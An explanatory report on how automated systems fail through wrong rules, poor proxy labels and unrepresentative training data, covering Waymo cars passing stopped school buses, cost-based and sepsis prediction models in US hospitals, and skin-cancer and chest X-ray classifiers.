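All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its left side. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator inside approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

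The school district in Austin, Texas, had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) describes 19 clips of Waymo cars illegally passing them, recorded between 19 August and 14 November. In one incident, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal.

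Waymo gave its explanation in December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The company's software has features that keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

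Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car was supposed to stay still for a school bus with its signals on, even if it was in another vehicle's way.

The district soon complained that five more violations had followed Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the update. Those five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because Waymo was still installing it and some of the cars may have had the old software. Later incidents are harder to explain this way. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. That month the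 district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two of its cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January 2026 the district's count had reached 24.

Waymo's December recall included no new software. It was the formal report of the November update, which Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier, so the two were one fix. Koopman wrote that Waymo seemed to have two failed fixes, apparently counting the update and the recall separately.

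### The incident of 12 January 2026

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). So far it has published a detailed account of one incident, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

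The NTSB described its findings as preliminary and had not determined a probable cause, so the headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far. The agent's answer was wrong, and the car moved after receiving it. But a driver in the car's position should have been able to answer the software's question by looking, in clear weather and daylight. Waymo's designers had also allowed a single remote answer to let the car proceed. The NTSB has not explained what the agent could see on the screen, or why the agent answered "No".

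### Three explanations

If Waymo's account is accurate, a wrong rule explains many of the incidents in the autumn of 2025. The software prioritised clearing the way for a bus over waiting for it. These aims rarely conflict around an ordinary city bus, which needs a clear road to leave, but they do when a school bus has stopped to hold up traffic. According to Waymo, the rule had existed before August without causing this behaviour, and became dangerous when engineers changed the predictions that fed into it. Koopman pointed out that if the failures were new, the millions of miles Waymo had driven earlier were evidence about different software. Waymo's filing supports that criticism because it describes such a change.

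However, Waymo's explanation does not cover everything. The company linked 12 citations from between 25 September and 14 November to the fault. Austin alone had recorded 19 passes by then, so at least seven either had another cause or were missing from Waymo's count. The rule about priority vehicles also cannot easily explain why some cars failed to stop at all.

Poor recognition might explain those cases. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some videos in which the Waymo car drove past the first stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus before passing the second. A car that stops too late has probably detected the bus or its signals too late, though a planner that braked late could produce the same behavior. The software's January query to remote staff about whether the signals were on is more direct evidence of poor recognition.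 Waymo also told local television that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, which suggests that the cars did not already recognize the lights reliably.

Many of the cars slowed down or stopped first, so they had detected something, but they may not have recognised it as a school bus with its signals on. A car might stop because a large vehicle is blocking its lane or because children are near the road, and then leave when that reason disappears.

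The third explanation, a wrong judgement of when to move again, fits the behaviour best. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, where a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear. In several videos, cars paused for a few seconds and then drove around the bus. But this explanation mostly describes what the cars did, not why. A car may move too early because a rule required it to clear the road, because it no longer detected the lights, or because a person in Michigan gave it a wrong answer.

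Critics have suggested another cause, Waymo's push for more assertive driving. The Verge Today made the connection after the fix had failed to stop the violations. This is possible, since a planner with a higher penalty for delay would leave sooner, but the public evidence is mainly timing. Waymo's filing describes a mechanism close to the opposite of assertiveness, in which the car moved to get out of the bus's way.

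The wrong rule is the best-supported explanation for the autumn 2025 incidents, although the evidence comes from Waymo, which wrote the rule. The later incidents probably have more than one cause. The only one that investigators have publicly reconstructed involved uncertain recognition followed by a human mistake, and it may not be typical. Much of the evidence that would help to separate the causes is not public. NHTSA demanded it from Waymo in December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which covers video of each incident overlaid with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, an explanation of each decision, and the criteria by which the software or remote staff could let a car proceed.

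### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt. It said in the recall report that the fault had caused no collisions, and that the cars' sensors and ability to avoid people kept working as the cars passed the buses. It also cited its overall crash record, claiming 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

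The absence of collisions is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the passes were safe. If one illegal pass in a thousand ended with a car hitting a child, a rate chosen only for illustration, 25 passes would still end without a collision more than 97% of the time. The law prohibits every pass because nobody can tell in advance when a child will run out from behind the bus.

Human drivers set a low standard here. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's. Austin's district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year, and Hafezizadeh put the current figure at a little over 7,000. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and early December, so Waymo's 19 were about one in 350. Waymo's cars broke the law about as often as other vehicles if they made up one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and more often if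 their share was smaller.

Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record might be ten times worse than human drivers'. By the same arithmetic, that would put Waymo's share at about one vehicle in 3,500. He did not show his working in that article, and the estimate seems to cover the whole record, not just the period after the update. Waymo's safety board reviewed rates of human violations before it decided on the recall, but the filing contains no figures. NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo car had met a stopped school bus, and outsiders cannot check either side's claim without that number.

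Koopman also argued that a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence. Comparing rates would be fairer, because Waymo's fleet covers as many miles in a year as roughly 8,000 average American drivers. But his concern still has some support, because the cars all run much the same software and one bad rule can produce the same violation in several cities at once. The shared software also means that one company can stop it.

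### The recall query and the decision to keep driving

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened its recall query, RQ26006. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, about three-quarters of the vehicles the company owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update.

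That finding shows that the update did not end the problem, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and the period afterwards may have been several times longer. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 12 in the next eight school months, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 1.5. The size of the fleet and the effort put into finding incidents may also have changed.

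The numbers would settle much of this, but NHTSA marked the total confidential. The news site Bot Mutiny quotes the filing in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) and found only eight publicly listed citations from the Austin district. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if true, but the months since March include the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Koopman noted that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

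Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses while it looked for the cause of the violations. In November 2025 the Austin school district demanded that the company stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. It could have argued that a pause might cause more injuries than it prevented, because its cars have fewer serious crashes than the human drivers who would replace them. But Koopman listed less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using parents' bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from buses. As far as he knew, Waymo had done neither.

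## Predicting the wrong quantity in medicine

Designers specify a driving system's behavior largely through penalties and rules, but they specify a clinical prediction model's task mainly through its label, the quantity it is trained to predict. If the label is a poor proxy for the intended target, the model can predict it perfectly and still direct help away from the people who need it. The usual accuracy tests can miss this specification error because they compare the model's predictions with the same faulty label.

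### How a perfect predictor can be wrong

Let X be everything in a patient's record that the model can use. Let Y be the quantity that matters for the decision, such as how ill the patient will be next year. Let Y∗ be the proxy in the training data, such as what the patient's care will cost. E[Y | X] is the average value of Y among patients with the same record X. The hospital needs E[Y | X], but a model trained on the proxy estimates E[Y∗ | X].

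To see why, suppose the training algorithm looks for the prediction f(X) with the smallest average squared error, and write m(X) for E[Y∗ | X]. For any f,

E[(Y∗ − f(X))²] = E[(Y∗ − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

The first term on the right is variation that no model could predict from X. The second term is zero only if f(X) equals m(X), so m(X) is the best possible model. If Y and Y∗ are on the same scale, its average error about the quantity that matters is

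E[Y∗ | X] − E[Y | X] = E[Y∗ − Y | X]

This expression does not include the number of patients in the training data. More records of the same kind bring f(X) closer to m(X), but this only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. The error may be harmless if the hospital only wants to rank patients and the proxy puts them in the right order, but it does harm when equally ill patients have different proxy values.

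Two hypothetical groups of 100 patients have exactly the same pattern of illness. Each patient in Group A receives $2,000 of care a year for each chronic condition. Each patient in Group B receives $1,500, perhaps because Group B's members live further from a clinic. The hospital offers extra nursing support to every patient whose care is predicted to cost at least $8,000.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly cost, group A | Yearly cost, group B |
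|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 20 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | 12 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | 8 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

A model that predicts every cost to the dollar selects 40 patients from group A and 8 from group B. Patients in group B need six conditions to qualify, compared with four in group A. This happens even if the model has no data on group membership, because last year's bills already reflect the difference. To correct the selection, the hospital would need a direct measure of illness for at least some patients, or a good estimate of how much care group B goes without.

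### Cost in place of illness

A commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care had this fault. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it at a large academic hospital, where they had access to its scores, inputs and training target. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

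The hospital's programme gave patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. Its designers deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

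The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm predicted cost, and its scores looked fair when the researchers checked them against cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. If R is the score and Y∗ is cost, the algorithm came close to satisfying E[Y∗ | R, Black] = E[Y∗ | R, White], but it failed the same test when Y∗ was replaced with a measure of illness.

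Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons, including difficulty with transport or childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients. They concluded that predicting costs accurately "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

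To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients selected automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illness, which no model has in advance, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

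A further experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models with the same method and kinds of input, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
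| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model identified. The new model was better at finding ill patients but worse at finding expensive ones. Because only the label changed, the comparison is unusually clear evidence that the label caused the difference.

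Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. When the manufacturer did this, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

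There were reasons to predict cost. It is easy to measure, sicker people usually cost more, and the programme existed partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues noted that such programmes save money mainly by preventing sudden crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

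The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. The Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients, despite being sicker, so some of their conditions may have gone undiagnosed. If so, the real gap in illness was wider than the recorded one.

### A sepsis model trained on doctors' recognition

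The label for the Epic Sepsis Model depended on whether doctors had recognised sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it. The original version is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The model updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes.

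Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and counted the illness as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices differ between hospitals and departments, so billing codes are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis. The codes also leave out patients whose sepsis nobody noticed.

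If we ignore patients billed for sepsis they never had, the model in effect estimates

P(billed as sepsis | X) = P(sepsis | X) × P(doctors recognise it | sepsis, X)

Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of sepsis. One has a high fever and low blood pressure, and doctors recognise 90% of cases like this. The other is elderly and confused but has no fever, and doctors recognise only 30% of such cases. A perfect predictor of the billing label would score the first patient at 36% and the second at 12%. These rates are invented, but they show how the label lowers the scores of the patients who would benefit most from a warning.

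Another problem was that Epic included antibiotics among the model's inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders antibiotics quickly. When the order pushes the score over the threshold, the doctor receives an alert about a patient they are already treating. The alert looks like a success because it comes before the patient formally meets the definition of sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

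### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. Their standard for sepsis was different, combining surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with a second definition that required both diagnosis codes and signs of illness. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model gave an alert (a score of 6 or more) in 6,971 and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these four numbers.

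| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It produced alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Random alerts for the same number of patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did better than chance, but not by much.

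The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it begins. A later study of the same model at other hospitals, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83. That fits Singh's explanation, since the model did well against a label similar to the one it was trained on. But the patients also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from the label.

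Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, 2021). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but this does not answer the main criticism. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, a higher one would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

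Epic's other argument is stronger. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and Epic said that in real use it would probably have identified these patients, who might otherwise have been missed. Treating even some of them sooner would have been a real benefit. But staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find each of these patients, and people tend to pay less attention to alarms that are usually false.

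### Accuracy before doctors act

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model could warn doctors of sepsis they did not already suspect. The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It took the highest score from a certain period of each hospitalisation, then shortened that period. The strictest test left out every score recorded after a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

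| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition. In the strictest test, the model ranked patients no better than chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

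Leakage probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Sepsis is also harder to predict earlier in a stay, when the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Under the same restriction, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model.

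Taking the highest score may also have lowered both models' measured performance. Half of the sepsis patients met the definition within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, which gave them more chances to reach a high score. If the researchers' cut-off left many of those longer periods in place, the AUC would understate how well the models ranked patients at any given moment. The practical conclusion still holds, because the model flagged only one sepsis case in five before clinicians acted.

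Epic responded with evidence about patients' outcomes. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, 2024) that other organisations had reported that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. Such evidence matters more than an AUC, because even a mediocre model could save lives if its alerts made staff check patients more often.

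But the mortality figure is weak. It comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital switched on the alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate would fall even if nobody's life was saved. For example, suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die before the change. Afterwards, 20 of 100 similar patients still die, but the hospital also diagnoses 50 patients with mild sepsis, of whom 1 dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%. The evidence on antibiotics is also mixed, since Kamran and colleagues cited another study that found no improvement in how soon patients received them.

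### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can now train the model on their own patients' records. Epic also changed the target to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company said doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped it decide this was the best definition for the new model.

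The new version ranks patients better than the original. In a 2025 evaluation at one hospital's emergency department, Dutta and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

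It also predicted sepsis much better before doctors acted. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the sepsis patients it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site.

False alarms remained common. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The score needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis patients at each site because they had fallen ill within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores before then.

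The new label still depends partly on what doctors do. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that these studies used, a patient has sepsis only if an organ is failing and clinicians have also ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis therefore counts as not having it. Live alerts can make this worse by prompting doctors to order a culture and antibiotics. The patient may then count as a sepsis case because of those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged this risk, but sepsis rates at their sites stayed close to earlier levels.

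Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the new model in the Mass General Brigham hospitals for almost six months, covering 198,494 encounters. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, within the range found at the four health systems, which suggests that live alerts had not greatly inflated the earlier results. But about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, most of whom were easy to recognise as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

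When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the model's AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although they wrote that its performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. A measure of precision rose in the same test, which suggests that the test covered a sicker group of patients, who are harder to tell apart. The model may therefore have relied less on doctors' suspicion than the fall in AUC suggests. Its scores could still reflect some of that suspicion, because its inputs include medications and procedures.

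These studies do not show how much the new target contributed to the improvement, because Epic also changed the type of model and where it was trained. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the label in their experiment.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version of its sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. A recent review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. This is a fair defence of the new version, but the findings still matter for hospitals that use the old one.

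### Whether any target is good enough

One could object that every target is a proxy. Health has many dimensions, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged, and no single number captures it. Even illness is a proxy here, because the hospital wants to know which patients a care programme would help most. It assumes that these are the sickest patients, but some of them may be too ill to benefit.

Sepsis has no agreed definition. In the Mass General Brigham data, 5,832 cases met Sepsis-3, 3,881 met the CDC's surveillance definition, and 2,366 met a definition based on Medicare's quality rules. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* reports that small differences in how researchers calculate Sepsis-3 can change a model's measured accuracy, mainly because some versions exclude more patients who fall ill soon after admission.

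The timing is also uncertain. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's new model gave a median warning of 3.4 hours at a threshold that caught about four in five cases. The figures come from different patients and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can predict Sepsis-3 in advance and still warn doctors after they would have wanted to start treatment.

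The objection rules out a perfect target, but some proxies are much better than others. A proxy is tolerable if replacing it with the real quantity would change few decisions. Hospitals can partly check this by comparing the scores with a measure not used in training, separately for each group of patients. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with blood tests and blood pressure readings. The check works less well for people who rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer test results.

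Developers can also train the same model on several reasonable labels and compare the patients each version selects. If the lists are similar, the choice of label matters little. In the care programme, the models had broadly similar overall accuracy but selected very different proportions of Black patients. The comparison can show that the label matters, but to choose the right one, the hospital has to decide whether the programme exists mainly to save money, prevent emergencies or treat the sickest people.

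Kamran and colleagues' test is useful for warning systems because it excludes predictions that come too late to give anyone new information. However, it includes only the sepsis cases that somebody eventually identified or that left clear signs in the records.

A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty. A hospital could turn on the alerts for randomly chosen wards and compare deaths among all patients on those wards with deaths on the other wards. Nobody would have to decide which patients had sepsis, so extra diagnoses of mild cases could not distort the result. The trial would need to be large, because most patients on any ward do not have sepsis. Neither of the 2026 evaluations of Epic's revised model measured its effect on deaths.

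## Training data that miss some patients and road users

A model with a sensible target can still fail people who are poorly represented in its training data. The data may contain too few examples of a group or situation, or they may contain enough examples but have poorer records or less accurate labels for one group than for others. Some examples may also be invented patients or simulated crashes rather than real cases. Collecting more data mainly helps with a shortage, and only if the new examples cover the underrepresented group or situation.

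### How an average hides a group

A model's overall error is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the cases multiplied by its error:

overall error = Σ (share of group *g* × error in group *g*)

Suppose a model is wrong in 30% of cases from a group that makes up 2% of all cases, and in 5% of the rest. The small group adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 percentage points and everyone else adds 0.98 × 5 = 4.9, so the overall error is 5.5%. If the model were wrong in only 5% of the small group's cases too, the overall error would be 5.0%. A buyer comparing two products could easily overlook that half-point difference.

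Training algorithms usually minimise a similar average. Halving the small group's error would lower the overall error by 0.3 points, while cutting everyone else's error from 5% to 4.6% would lower it by 0.4. If the model can't do both, training favours the majority.

A model's error rate on a small group is also hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 cases would include about 20 from this group, and the model would get about 6 of them wrong. A tester could conclude only that the group's true error rate is probably between 12% and 54%.

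### Skin cancer on dark skin

Dermatologists often record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes an algorithm whose validation data had less than 3% type V skin and one case of type VI.

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, tested how well three algorithms that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant work on darker skin. They collected 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford's clinics had biopsied, so laboratory results showed which were cancer. They matched 207 images of dark skin (types V and VI) with 208 of light skin (types I and II), mainly by diagnosis, age and sex.

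| Algorithm | AUC in earlier tests | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers caught, light skin | Cancers caught, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | Few | Few |

On dark skin, DeepDerm ranked lesions no better than chance, and ModelDerm caught about 6 of 48 cancers. But all three algorithms also did much worse on light skin than in their earlier tests. The new images were harder to classify because a doctor had found each lesion suspicious enough to biopsy, and many showed uncommon diseases. When the researchers kept only common diseases, overall AUCs rose to between 0.64 and 0.74. The gap between skin tones then disappeared for ModelDerm, whose training data included Asian as well as white patients, but remained for the other two.

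In the same study, three dermatologists judged the same photographs, and their majority verdict caught 72% of cancers on light skin but 59% on dark skin. Many skin algorithms are trained on verdicts like these, so more cancers on dark skin could be mislabelled even in a collection with equal numbers of images of light and dark skin.

None of these tests measured performance in clinics. Anyone could use ModelDerm through a website, while the other two algorithms were developed from existing research datasets. An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), notes that most developers do not share their algorithms, which limited what the researchers could test. A later meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found a smaller average gap, with an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin.

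Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that diseases missing from training data matter more than missing skin tones. They took a model trained on skin cancer images, kept its learned image features fixed, and trained a simple new classifier on top for each test. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares it got right in each category) was 0.62 on familiar cancer images. It was 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions missing from its original training, where guessing would score about 0.14. The gaps between skin tones were 0.10 to 0.18 across the four models they tested, and the worst-served group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another.

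The evidence is strong for unfamiliar diseases but weaker for skin tone. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the researchers measured the gap between the best and worst groups, which chance alone usually makes larger than zero. They also trained each new classifier on the Stanford images, which include all skin tones. Daneshjou and colleagues had found that further training on those images closed the gap between skin tones, so a small gap here does not show that the original models were fair.

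### X-rays with unreliable labels

The best-known study of chest X-rays found gaps that a shortage of examples cannot easily explain. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on three large US collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients in total. One of the model's outputs was "no finding", meaning that it detected no disease. For each group *g*, they calculated the underdiagnosis rate:

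P(model reports "no finding" | disease in the record, group *g*)

In the collection with the most information about patients, the models missed illness more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were too ready to call them healthy, rather than simply less accurate for them. In a collection from a research hospital, however, the models missed illness most often in men and people over 80. That hospital selects patients for its studies, and the estimate for the over-80s was based on very few images.

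Women supplied 45% of all the images, so they were not missing from the data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected errors in the labels, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports and doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that the test labels came from the same reports and could contain the same mistakes. Suppose 100 women are ill and doctors miss the illness in 30 of them. The labels list 70 as ill and 30 as healthy. A model that copies the doctors perfectly also misses those 30 women, but its measured underdiagnosis rate is 0 out of 70. If a model instead identifies all 100 as ill, it appears to raise 30 false alarms.

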